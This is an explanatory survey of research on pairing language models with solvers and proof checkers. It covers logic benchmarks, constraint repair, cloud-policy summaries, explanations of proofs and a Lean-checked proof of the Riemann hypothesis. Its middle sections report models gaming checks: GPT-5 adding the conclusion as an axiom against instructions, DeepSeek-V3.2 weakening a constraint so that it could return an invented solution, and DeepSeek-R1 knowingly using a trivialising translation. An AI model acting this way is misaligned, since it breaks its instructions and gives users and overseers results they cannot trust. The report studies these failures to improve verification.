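Lean accepted 98% to 99% of GPT-5's outputs and 87% to 97% of DeepSeek-R1's. In earlier work with models such as GPT-4, only 10% to 15% of attempts to write the translation and proof together succeeded. In the baseline, 94% to 98% of the definite answers were right, and the models answered "uncertain" 27% to 43% of the time. When told to prove a particular answer, they reported failure 40% to 76% of the time. After the researchers removed faulty problems, each model proved both answers for at most 4 of the FOLIO problems in either version. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming.

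Claude Opus 4.5, used as a judge, examined the translations behind 124 wrong definite answers from the one-pass runs and classified 29 as unfaithful. The share was 35% in the nudged version and 16% in the other two combined, so the nudge may have had some effect.

The judge called the other 95 translations faithful. This is surprising, because a valid proof from a faithful translation can't give a wrong answer if the premises are consistent. Some of the problems were flawed. Seven of the FOLIO problems had contradictory premises, and another placed Beijing in northern China but gave "uncertain" as the answer to whether it is in southern China. The judge also missed six errors in the 50 verdicts that Kim and colleagues checked by hand.

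In one case the judge missed, the conclusion was about "a design by Max", meaning one he had created. DeepSeek-R1 translated this as a design that Max adores and answered "true", but the correct answer was "false". An unfaithful translation can also lead to the right answer, and most of the study's warning signs would not detect that.

### Fixing the premises before the proof

Kim and colleagues also tested whether separating translation and proof into two stages would change the results. In the first stage, the model wrote a file containing the axioms and the theorem, with a placeholder for the proof. In the second, it received this file and the original English, and was told to add the proof and change nothing else.

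The results were worse. On FOLIO, the share of definite answers that were right fell from 94% to 71% for GPT-5 and from 94% to 78% for DeepSeek-R1. The problems whose correct answer was "uncertain" show most clearly whether a model will state something its premises don't support. In 207 attempts at these problems, GPT-5 gave a definite answer 13 times with the one-pass baseline and 90 times with the two-stage design.

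GPT-5 added axioms in the second stage in 107 of its 909 attempts, despite its instructions. The researchers set aside two of these because the problems were faulty, and the judge classified the rest:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| A common-sense fact missing from the premises | 17 |
| A fact with no basis in the premises or common sense | 13 |
| An axiom that contradicted the others | 12 |
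| Another unfaithful change | 2 |
| Nothing unfaithful | 2 |

GPT-5 usually seems to have added axioms after failing to find a proof. On problems where it added an axiom in some runs but not in others, it averaged 2.06 attempts in the runs with an added axiom and 1.31 in the runs without one.

The 17 common-sense facts are harder to fault than the rest. Olausson and colleagues counted it as a failure when GPT-4 left out that Harry was a person, but Kim's judge might classify adding that fact as fabricated world knowledge. People routinely rely on unstated facts, and proofs often need them. A system could list such additions separately so that a reader can accept or reject them.

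Ordinary software could also have prevented all 107 additions. In the second stage, GPT-5 returned a complete file, so it could change the axioms despite instructions not to. If a program had pasted the new proof into the original file, Lean would have rejected any proof that relied on an added axiom.

This would have made little difference to DeepSeek-R1, which added or modified an axiom only twice. Its errors were in the first stage, where there was no earlier version to compare with. Repeating the translation, as Amazon's product does, can reveal some of these errors, because the models did not always translate a sentence the same way. "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

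### Medals in Tokyo

Case 177 in FOLIO shows how the two models differed. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The conclusion is that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games, and the answer key marks it as true.

The premise names a place and the conclusion names an event, so the proof needs a rule to connect them: if an event took place somewhere, and a country won the most medals there, then that country won the most medals at the event. The text does not state this rule. The two models handled the gap as follows:

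| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation of the premise | The US won the most medals in the location Tokyo | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics |
| Translation of the conclusion | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics |
| Second stage | Added the conclusion as an axiom | Changed nothing |
| Answer given | Uncertain | True |
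| Marked as | Wrong | Right |

DeepSeek-R1's premise was identical to the conclusion, so the proof was trivial. The model noted in its written reasoning that this interpretation "would make the theorem trivial", but used it anyway. The judge did not notice the problem. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully and could not prove the conclusion. It then added the conclusion as an axiom, but acknowledged in its answer that this was illegitimate and reported "uncertain".

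DeepSeek-R1's interpretation is plausible, since most readers would take the premise to be about the Olympics. But the missing rule should be stated explicitly, because it can fail. Tokyo also hosted the summer Games in 1964, so "the most medals in Tokyo" could refer to either event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the place as an event, so anyone who reads only the Lean file can't see this assumption.

Models stronger than GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, may translate more faithfully, but a proof checker's guarantee will still not cover the translation. Kim and colleagues see the same gap in proposals for "guaranteed safe AI", in which a verifier would prove that an AI system meets a safety specification. If a language model writes the specification, the proof may be about the wrong requirement.

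### Repair from a set of conflicting constraints

When a solver finds that a set of constraints has no solution, either the problem is impossible or the translation is wrong. Sarkar built a system that helps the model tell which. A program removes the constraints one at a time, putting back any whose removal resolves the conflict. This leaves a minimal conflicting set, in which every constraint is necessary for the conflict. The model receives this set and can either correct a mistranslated constraint or report that the problem is impossible.

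One test problem asked for a three-colour colouring of four points, all connected to each other, in which no connected points matched, which is impossible. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told only that the solver had found no answer, it weakened the colouring rule and returned a colouring in which two connected points matched. When it was told that the colouring rule was the source of the conflict, it judged the rule correct, left it unchanged and reported that the problem had no solution.

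DeepSeek-V3.2 invented solutions to 11 of 14 impossible problems (79%) when given the plain error message, the usual method of repair, but to only one (7%) when given the minimal conflicting set. The same model invented no solutions when it answered directly, without a solver, so the conflicting set mostly fixed a problem that the plain error message had created.

The other model, Gemma 4 31B, invented solutions to 21% of the impossible problems when it answered directly, but to none with chain-of-thought prompting or either kind of repair. Across all 77 problems, it got 98.7% right with chain-of-thought and 89.6% with the solver and the conflicting sets.

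The solver system got every problem right in six of the seven categories, including seating plans and timetables, but only a third of the duty rosters. Roster rules require counting across a group, such as how many people work each day, and Gemma often encoded these rules wrongly.

Sarkar argues that the solver is useful because it provides certificates and never invents a solution, but the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 contradict the second claim. A solver certifies the problem as encoded, so a model that deletes a constraint gets a certified solution to an easier problem. The minimal conflicting set can't help when the model forgets a constraint and the remaining ones still have a solution, because there is no conflict.

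### Twenty drafts and a filter

Ni and colleagues deal with bad translations by producing many and discarding those that can't be right. For each LSAT question, a model drafts up to 20 plans in English and writes a program from each. A solver then tests the answer options against each program. If no option fits, or more than one does, the system discards the program. It then chooses an answer by a vote among the remaining programs.

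With GPT-4, the filter raised the score from 45.1% to 78.4%. Without it, extra drafts soon stopped helping, because many of the programs ran but were contradictory or ambiguous. On three easier sets of puzzles, where the score was already above 98%, the filter made almost no difference.

The filter relies on multiple-choice tests having exactly one correct option, which gives the system information about the answer before it starts. Most questions from a chatbot's users come without this guarantee. If a user's facts leave two outcomes possible, a filter that accepts only translations with one outcome would discard the correct translation and might keep a wrong one.

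Even on the LSAT, the filter did not remove all the errors. The system answered 91.7% of the questions, and 85.5% of those answers were right. About one answer in seven was wrong, although a solver had derived each wrong answer without error from a program with exactly one solution. In some of these cases a correct program passed the filter but was outvoted, and in others no correct program passed.

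The method also uses many tokens, about 125,000 per question for twenty drafts with GPT-4o. But at most part of the benefit came from using more tokens. With roughly 30,000 tokens per question, a vote among the surviving programs from five drafts got 64.0% of the questions right, compared with 38.5% for a vote among 15 chain-of-thought answers.

### Checking premises before the solver uses them

In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) check the facts and rules that a language model proposes before the solver can use them. The checks vary with the type of question. For legal questions, the system limits which kinds of fact the model may propose and excludes any that the rules are supposed to derive. In the shop's case, a model could record the date of a cancellation, but the solver would have to derive the customer's entitlement to a refund from the rules. This restriction blocks the error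 that GPT-5 made most often in the two-stage Lean test.

The system also extracts the facts twice and abstains if the two attempts lead to different answers. On questions about contracts, a language model then checks the facts against the source text again.

On 240 legal questions that took two to four steps, a solver without these checks got 98.8% right, compared with 87.9% for the best method without a solver. With the fact limits and the agreement rule, the score was 97.1%. The checked system answered 233 questions, all correctly, and abstained on the other seven. The unchecked solver had failed on only three questions, so it had correctly answered at least four of the seven on which the checked system abstained. In these runs, only the prompt imposed the fact limits. To test a version in which software enforces the limits afterwards, the researchers added forbidden facts to the recorded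 proposals.

A separate test on contracts measured the effect of rechecking facts against the source. With DeepSeek as the language model, rechecking withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had passed the agreement rule, along with 51 correct answers. With another model, Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. The model that rechecks a fact can misread the contract in the same way as the model that extracted it, so some errors pass both times. In the main results on contracts, 88.7% of the DeepSeek version's answers were right, at a coverage of 79.9%.

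Li, Qiu and colleagues describe these checks as a way to decide which answers to release, not to make the system more accurate. Their certificates do not guarantee that the facts match the source, because the researchers did not show that the checker's judgments about ordinary language are sound.

Ordinary software can sometimes do this checking without a second language model. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) ran Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a laptop, on 120 puzzles about ordering up to seven items. The model had to quote the words that supported each constraint. If the quotation showed that the model had reversed two items, a fixed program swapped them back.

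Qwen3-4B got 31.7% of the ordering puzzles right when it answered directly and 27.5% when it translated them for a solver. When a program checked and corrected the translations before the solver ran, the score rose to 93.3% with the same translation prompt. The corrections work because ordering puzzles use a few simple relations, such as "before" and "after". On a more complicated type of ordering puzzle, the method failed badly with another small model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning.

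### How much a solver adds

Pan and colleagues reported in 2023 that *Logic-LM* improved on direct prompting by an average of 39.2% and on chain-of-thought prompting by 18.4% across five sets of problems. Later results vary widely. The table gives the share of all questions that each system got right, so an abstention counts as a failure unless it was the correct answer.

| Source | Model | Problems | Chain-of-thought | With a solver |
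|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olausson and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | FOLIO | 54.9% | 62.6% |
| Olausson and colleagues | GPT-4 | FOLIO | 75.3% | 72.5% |
| Olausson and colleagues | GPT-4 | ProofWriter | About 72% | 98.3% |
| Ni and colleagues | GPT-4 | LSAT | 35.1% | 78.4% |
| Ni and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | LSAT | 83.0% | 93.8% |
| Ni and colleagues | Kimi K2.5 | LSAT | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Sarkar | Gemma 4 31B | Rosters, seating and similar | 98.7% | 89.6% |
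| Li, Qiu and colleagues | K3 | Legal questions | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Ramírez and Alvarez | Qwen3-4B | Ordering puzzles | 28.3% | 93.3% |

Solvers helped most when the model reasoned poorly by itself but could translate the problem, or when a program could repair its translation. On the LSAT questions, the advantage shrank as models improved and disappeared with Kimi K2.5, released in 2026. Ni and colleagues found faults in nine of the 230 questions, so even a perfect reasoner would score only about 96%, which left little room for improvement. Results on the legal questions suggest that a solver can still help a recent model when a problem has many steps or when a link in the middle is missing.

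These scores don't measure how much easier an answer is to check when a solver produces it. A reader has to check only the translation, rather than every step of a chain-of-thought, to know whether the answer follows. This saves a great deal of work on a roster with a hundred constraints and millions of possible arrangements, as long as someone reads the constraints.

### A valid answer to a different question

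Solvers and proof checkers are not the only formal tools that could support a claim. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey 121 works on formal methods and fact-checking, and sort the tools by what they give to a second person who wants to check the result. Each kind of evidence can be technically correct and still be useless:

| Evidence | What it guarantees | What it assumes | How it fails |
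|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or derivation | The conclusion follows from the formal premises | The formulas mean the same as the original sentences | It proves a different claim |
| Witness or counterexample | There is a case in which a property fails | The case could also occur in the world | The conflict exists only in the formal version |
| Certificate | A property holds for every input in a stated set | The set includes what an attacker would really do | The attacker does something outside the set |
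| Bound on a probability | An event is more or less likely than a stated figure | The model matches measured behaviour | The model does not fit, or is too large to calculate |
| Verdict on a single run | The system obeyed or broke a rule on this occasion | The monitor can observe the relevant events | The record leaves out the failure |

A certificate might guarantee, for example, that no small change to a photograph's pixels will alter a detector's result. This guarantee doesn't help when someone presents a genuine photograph of one event as a picture of another, because every pixel is authentic.

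Kekatos and colleagues call a valid proof of a mistranslated claim a "confidently wrong certificate". They consider it worse than no certificate, because it can survive scrutiny that would expose a prediction without a proof. Most people who read a fact-check can't inspect the formula, so for them the certificate would only make the error more convincing. The judgment may be too harsh when the reader knows the notation and can check the translation.

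The survey's main example is the claim "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025". Before a solver can check it, someone has to choose the population, the measure of unemployment, the dates to compare and the revision of the data. The percentage is also ambiguous, because a fall in the rate from 5.0% to 4.5% is 10% in relative terms but only half a percentage point. A solver could correctly confirm the claim on one reading and reject it on the other. Kekatos and colleagues found no formal method for this first step of deciding what a claim means.

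They also point out that the usual fact-checking benchmarks give the same score to a system that derives its verdict from the evidence and one that guesses the same label. The medals problem had the same flaw, since the model that translated the premise unfaithfully was the one that matched the answer key. They recommend reporting translation errors separately from final-answer accuracy.

Translation is easier for some claims than for others. The survey cites *VeriFin*, which uses a solver to check financial claims against filed company data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92. *ProoFVer*, also in the survey, works on the words of the claim instead of translating it into a formal language. A model changes the words step by step and labels how each change affects the meaning, and a fixed procedure turns the labels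 into a verdict. The model still has to choose the changes and label them correctly.

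## Explaining verified results in plain English

A solver's output may be the single word "unsat", a list of values or a derivation thousands of lines long. A program or language model that puts this output into plain English can introduce errors, even if the translation into logic was faithful and the solver made no mistake.

### What a cloud policy permits

Companies that keep files on rented servers write access control policies, which set out who may do what with which files. The servers apply these policies exactly, so a badly written one can expose customers' data. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) mentions leaks at Dow Jones and Verizon in which the servers worked as configured.

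An AWS policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests. AWS grants a request only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. In the paper's example, a musician wants to share some songs and lyrics. In simplified form, the policy is:

```
Allow everyone to read any file
Deny everyone to read any file except mp3s/A1/*.mp3 and lyrics/A1/*.txt
```

The asterisk stands for any string of characters. The second statement blocks access to everything outside the two groups of files, so the public can read only those files. To see this, a reader has to combine a general permission with a ban that has exceptions. Longer policies can contain many such statements.

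### Fluent descriptions and poor predictions

Vatsa and colleagues tested language models on 587 AWS policies, 41 from user forums and the rest altered versions of those. A model first described each policy in English. In a fresh conversation, it wrote a new policy from the description alone, then described the new policy. A solver checked whether the original and new policies allowed the same requests. The model also had to predict whether the original policy would allow each of 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed.

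Among the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, the two descriptions scored 91% to 96% on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The share of new policies equivalent to the originals ranged from 36.0% to 93.7%. The models predicted only 59.1% to 67.9% of the requests correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Grok 3 had the best score on all three measures. It rebuilt an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, so its descriptions must usually have preserved the content, yet it mispredicted the outcome of about a third of the requests. This is probably because a model can describe a policy by paraphrasing each statement in turn, without working out which requests would succeed. For example, "Everyone may read any file, but nobody may read files outside these two groups" is fluent, accurate and sufficient to rebuild the musician's policy. The similarity between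 descriptions is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that overlooks the same exception twice will produce two matching descriptions. Newer models would probably make better predictions.

### From a policy to a pattern

Vatsa and colleagues built PolicySummarizer, a tool that uses the language model for less of the work. The policy is already in a formal language, so an ordinary program, rather than a language model, translates it into a logical formula whose solutions are the permitted requests.

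The program then builds a finite-state automaton, a machine that reads a file's name and location one character at a time. Each character can change the machine's state, and the machine accepts the file if it finishes in one of certain states. It accepts exactly the files that the policy makes available to somebody. The program then converts the automaton into a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns in text.

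For the musician's policy, the resulting expression is exact but more than 4,000 characters long. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, shortened it to fewer than 40 characters, equivalent to "mp3s/A1/*.mp3 or lyrics/A1/*.txt". The user therefore receives a short pattern, not an English sentence. It covers only the files, not who may read them or under what conditions, though the researchers think the method could include these.

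### Counting what a description covers

To check the short pattern, the program divides the number of names that both patterns accept by the number that at least one of them accepts, so identical patterns score 1. If a policy made 100 files available and the short pattern covered 90 of them plus 20 others, the score would be 90/120, or 0.75.

Many patterns accept infinitely many names, so the program considers only names up to a maximum length, which is 100 characters for AWS. It counts routes through the automata instead of listing the names. If the score reaches a threshold the user sets, the program shows the short pattern. Otherwise it shows the long, exact one.

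A small mistake can lower the score sharply. If the short pattern left out the dot in ".mp3", it would also accept "songmp3". Any of 95 printable characters could then appear where the dot belongs, so the score would be about 0.01.

The score can also be high when the pattern misses something important. Suppose a policy makes everything in a folder called "public" available except one file of passwords, and the short pattern omits the exception. The pattern is wrong about only one name out of a number more than 180 digits long, so it would pass practically any threshold below 1. The count weights every possible name equally, whether or not a file has that name or anyone would mind its release. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of exactly 1 for important reviews, which would reject this pattern as long as the program compares the counts without rounding.

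The tool was tested on 746 policies from AWS, Microsoft and Google, using the best of five language-model attempts for each. For 689 policies (92%), the short pattern matched the exact one on strings up to the maximum length. For another 34, the two had almost nothing in common, and the remaining 23 were in between. The average score of 0.93 is therefore a poor guide to any single policy. At a threshold of 1, the tool would return the long expression for the other 57 policies. That expression is correct but may be unreadable.

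### A test with 41 people

Vatsa and colleagues also recruited 41 graduate students and software engineers, who reported moderate experience with AWS. Each participant answered questions using the raw policies, then answered the same questions using PolicySummarizer. One task used a policy with several narrow rules and one broad rule that gave access to every storage folder. In the other, participants had to say what had changed between two policies that looked different but permitted the same requests.

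| Question | Right with the raw policy | Right with PolicySummarizer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the policy make available? | 25 (61%) | 41 (100%) |
| Name something available outside the reports folder | 29 (71%) | 35 (85%) |
| What did the change make available? | 18 (44%) | 39 (95%) |
| What did the change block? | 16 (39%) | 38 (93%) |

Everyone used the raw policies first, because the tool's output would have given away the answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing the questions twice. To estimate how much, the researchers used the question about the reports folder, where the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Twelve people got it wrong the first time, and six more people were right the second time. If a second look alone had also corrected half the errors on the hardest question, 28 or 29 people would have got it right, but 38 did. A second look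 may not help equally on every question, but the difference between the estimate and the result is large.

The rise from 39% to 93% probably doesn't show that the tool's language model helped. The correct answer was that the change had blocked nothing, and a solver can prove this by itself. In the published procedure, the program stops when it finds an empty set, before calling the language model. The study also had no group that read a language model's ordinary explanation of the policies, so it can't show whether PolicySummarizer is better than asking a chatbot.

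### The verdict and the sentence

PolicySummarizer can check the language model's wording against an automaton because the wording is still in a formal notation. An English sentence can't be checked this way. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes the general problem. Along with its verdict, a solver can produce a certificate that a separate program uses to confirm the verdict. The certificate can be a solution to the formula or a proof that none exists. Either way, it covers only the formula, not the sentence that a language model writes afterwards.

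Even a solver's one-word verdict needs interpreting. To test whether the shop's rules guarantee every refund within 14 days, an engineer asks the solver to find a refund that takes longer. "Unsatisfiable" means no such refund is possible, so the answer to the original question is yes. A language model that took the word to mean "no" would wrongly tell the customer that the rules don't guarantee a refund within 14 days, even though the certificate was valid.

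Huang and Deng tested five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, small by current standards. Each model received a formula, a verified verdict and a note on what each possible verdict would mean. It had to explain the result and end with two lines giving the verdict and the conclusion. When nothing in the input was misleading, four of the models always reported the result correctly. The fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. It is unclear whether all 240 cases were Llama's, which would make its error rate about 2%, or were spread over the five models, which would make it about 8%. Misleading text in the input made reversals far more common.

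These figures cover only the last two lines of each response. Huang and Deng did not grade the explanations above them, where a model has much more room for error.

### Printing the answer directly

Huang and Deng recommend that the language model not write the conclusion. Instead, a person writes a sentence in advance for each verdict, such as "Yes, every refund arrives within 14 days" for "unsatisfiable" and "No, some refunds can take longer" for "satisfiable". A program then prints the sentence for the solver's verdict. Two sentences are easy to check, and the language model cannot reverse them. A template can also have a blank for a date or a price if the solver supplies the value.

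Huang and Deng prove that if the formula matches the question, a program can guarantee the conclusion in this way exactly when the answer can be computed from the verdict.

Most follow-up questions don't meet the condition. A customer who learns that a refund can take 14 days may ask why, whether the law allows it, and whether to complain. The verdict doesn't settle any of these:

- The reason is somewhere in the derivation, but someone has to choose which steps matter to the customer.
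- A caveat about the legal limit depends on a law that nobody gave to the solver.
- Advice depends on what the customer wants and how much trouble a complaint would be.

A company could print the verdict from a template and let a language model write the rest. Unless the company clearly marked which part was verified, customers would probably assume that the whole reply was.

### Errors in explanations of proofs

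An explanation that goes beyond the verdict can be checked against the certificate. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) did this for 420 certificates about financial compliance procedures. A typical certificate might record that a search of the first 11 steps of a procedure found no violation, and list the stages examined, such as identity checks. One language model explained the certificate in English, and another tried to reconstruct the certificate from the explanation alone. An ordinary program then compared the reconstruction with the original. The explanation passed if the reconstruction contained no wrong facts.

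The researchers tried all 16 pairings of four models. Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles did best, with 76.1% of its explanations passing. The models misspelled names, dropped items from long lists and assigned items to the wrong part of a proof.

The true error rate could be lower than the remaining 23.9%, because the second model may misread a correct explanation. But the test can also miss a serious omission, because leaving out a fact lowers a separate completeness score and causes a failure only if the reconstruction then contains something wrong. For example, if an explanation leaves out "in the first 11 steps", the reader will think the search covered procedures of any length.

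Rodriguez and colleagues also trained a small model for this one task, and 90.0% of its explanations passed. It can copy names directly from the certificate, which prevents misspellings. It also had up to 37 attempts at each explanation, while the language models had one. With its best single setting, only 61.7% of its explanations passed. For the harder kinds of certificate, a program chose among the attempts using the same reconstruction test that produced the final score, so the 90.0% is probably somewhat inflated.

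Hattori, Matsuzaki and Fujiwara (2025), in *Natural Language Translation of Formal Proofs through Informalization of Proof Steps*, had GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, explain 1,242 steps from Lean proofs in English, and people graded the explanations. When the model filled in templates such as "By using [theorems], [goalsBefore] becomes [goalsAfter]", with plain-English descriptions of the theorems to draw on, 89% of its explanations were correct and 5% contained false information. Without the templates, only 54% were correct, but 2.5% contained false information. Most of the other failures left out something necessary or included something irrelevant. The templates made the model give more details, some of which were wrong.

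Summarising a whole proof also requires deciding what to leave out. Hattrori and colleagues found that when GPT-4.1-mini summarised all the steps at once, 4 of 17 summaries had serious inconsistencies or contained reasoning that was not in the proof. They found no comparable problems when the model summarised one part at a time.

*AIProver* (2026), which describes a system for formalising mathematics, gives a more optimistic view of this step. It argues that language models translate formal text into English far more reliably than the reverse, because formal text states every assumption and leaves nothing to guess. It says the remaining errors are mostly omissions and shifts in meaning, which a judge can catch by comparing the two versions. The argument about reliability is convincing, but catching the remaining errors depends on the judge, and the automatic judges in Priyanka and colleagues'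 study of knowledge-graph triples missed nearly all the unsupported additions.

### Sentences built by rule

Fixed templates avoid these errors, but Rodriguez and colleagues consider them inflexible because people have to write new ones for every kind of certificate. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, 2026) describes a more general method, a program called Informath that uses a grammar instead of a language model to translate formal mathematics into English, French, German or Swedish. From one formal statement about two odd integers, a and c, it produces three English sentences, ending with "Then ab + bc is even for all integers b."

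Text generated by rules can still be ambiguous. "Every number is not even" may mean that no number is even, or only that some numbers are not. Ranta asked readers and found that they disagreed, so the program uses "it is not the case that every number is even" for the second meaning. It can also add "either" to "A and B or C" to show which parts belong together.

A reliable translation back into English can also expose earlier mistakes. If a language model has formalised the wrong theorem, a mathematician who doesn't know Lean can notice this by reading Informath's English version. Ranta argues that this translation needs dependable tools because no program can check whether an English text matches its formal source.

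The method requires people to supply the vocabulary for each new concept. It works better for statements than for proofs, and Informath's handling of proofs is unfinished. A formal proof is 10 to 20 times as long as the textbook version, so a readable account has to leave out at least 90% of it, and rules of grammar don't determine which parts a reader can do without.

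## Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics is the most favourable case for joining a language model to a symbolic system. A famous conjecture keeps the same meaning for decades, so people can translate it into logic once and take as long as they need. A company's rules, by contrast, change, and its customers word their questions in countless ways. In November 2026, a language model joined to a symbolic system produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859.

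### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, the proof checker from the English logic problems, relies on a small program called the kernel. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as having the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them. A person or a language model writes a proof, the rest of Lean expands it until every step is explicit, and the kernel checks the steps. Here is a very short theorem with its proof:

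```
theorem four_is_even : ∃ k : ℕ, 4 = 2 * k := ⟨2, rfl⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that some natural number k satisfies 4 = 2 × k. The proof after it gives 2 as that number, and `rfl` stands for the step "both sides have the same value". Lean substitutes 2 for k, calculates 2 × 2 and accepts the proof. If a model had given 3, the calculation would have produced 6, and Lean would have rejected the proof.

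Longer proofs build on theorems that the kernel has already accepted. To conclude B from a theorem of the form "if A, then B", a proof must supply a proof of A. The kernel checks that this proof establishes A itself and not something similar.

The kernel therefore rejects any false step a language model proposes. It receives only the step, so the model's confidence and explanations don't affect the result. After a rejection, the model has to try other steps until the kernel accepts one.

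An author can still leave a gap by typing `sorry` in place of a proof, or declare a new axiom. But a built-in command lists every axiom and gap that a theorem depends on. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the list should contain only three standard axioms, one of which lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection. Any other axiom is therefore easy to spot in ordinary mathematics, unlike in the English logic problems, where every puzzle needed its own axioms and an invented one could pass as a premise.

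Proof checkers can contain bugs of their own, so Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recommends running a proof through several independent ones.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that those other points all have a real part of 1/2.

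On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's language model, Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports his explanation that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day, too soon for anyone to have read that many pages.

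Mathlib is a shared library of formal mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that it has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a couple of lines long. The statement is that, for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that put the statement into Mathlib. The paper appeared 16 months before the proof, so experts had settled what a proof would have to show before they had one to judge.

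The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's files also prove four other theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked all five. The table compares the communities' verification with the two sets of checks in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

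| | Communities, 21 November | Rubinstein, 21 November | Rubinstein, 26 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 17 million lines | 17 million lines | 76,000 lines |
| Theorems | The Riemann hypothesis | All five | The same five |
| Compilation | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | All 175,187 files compiled | All 794 files compiled |
| Statement | Two programs compared it with a separate file that uses only Mathlib | He set out the five statements and explained what they mean | A program compared them with a separate file |
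| Axioms | Not reported separately | Only the three standard ones | Only the three standard ones |
| Checkers | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several others | Lean's kernel and nanoda | Six, including all of those named here |

The statement is compared with a separate file in case a line somewhere in the 175,187 files changes what a symbol means. For the same reason, Sutherland confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 8,322 of his Mathlib files matched the official copy byte for byte. The communities ran the checkers on an exported version of the proof that contains no runnable code, so nothing in Alpöge's files could interfere with the checking. Con-leche and con-ron also come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

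Alpöge and Claude worked for months to find the proof. Nanoda, an independent checker, checked it in 28 minutes on a machine running 80 threads. Two older versions of other checkers returned no verdict, rather than a guess, because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted the 76,000-line version. It proves the same five statements, so nobody had to recheck what they meant.

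### What a person still has to read

The kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. A person must read the statement, the definitions it depends on and the list of axioms to judge whether it is the intended one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

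Lean accepts this as a definition, but nobody will ever prove it, so the mistake wastes effort but doesn't lead Lean to certify anything false. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove than the intended one do more harm.

The formal statement of the generalized Riemann hypothesis could have been too strong or too weak. Alpöge's release contains its own statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which had not been through Mathlib's review. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that two of them depend on using < rather than ≤, which excludes genuine zeros whose real part is 0. With ≤, both statements would have been false and impossible to prove. If the condition had excluded too many zeros, the theorem would have been weaker, and the kernel would still have accepted a proof of it.

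Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of the theorems. Buzzard writes that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" might assume that the code covers the main theorem.

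Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Many of these describe the sporadic groups, which fit none of the regular families, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

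This is reasonable, because a mistake in defining a sporadic group would probably leave the real one off the list and make the theorem false. But the same reasoning doesn't cover a definition of "finite simple group" that is too narrow, which would leave fewer groups to classify and make the theorem easier to prove.

### A true theorem about nothing

The extreme case is a theorem that applies to nothing at all. A prime is a number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. Suppose a model defines it with "and" (∧) where it needs "or" (∨), so that every divisor has to equal both:

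```
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  n > 1 ∧ ∀ d : ℕ, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∧ d = n

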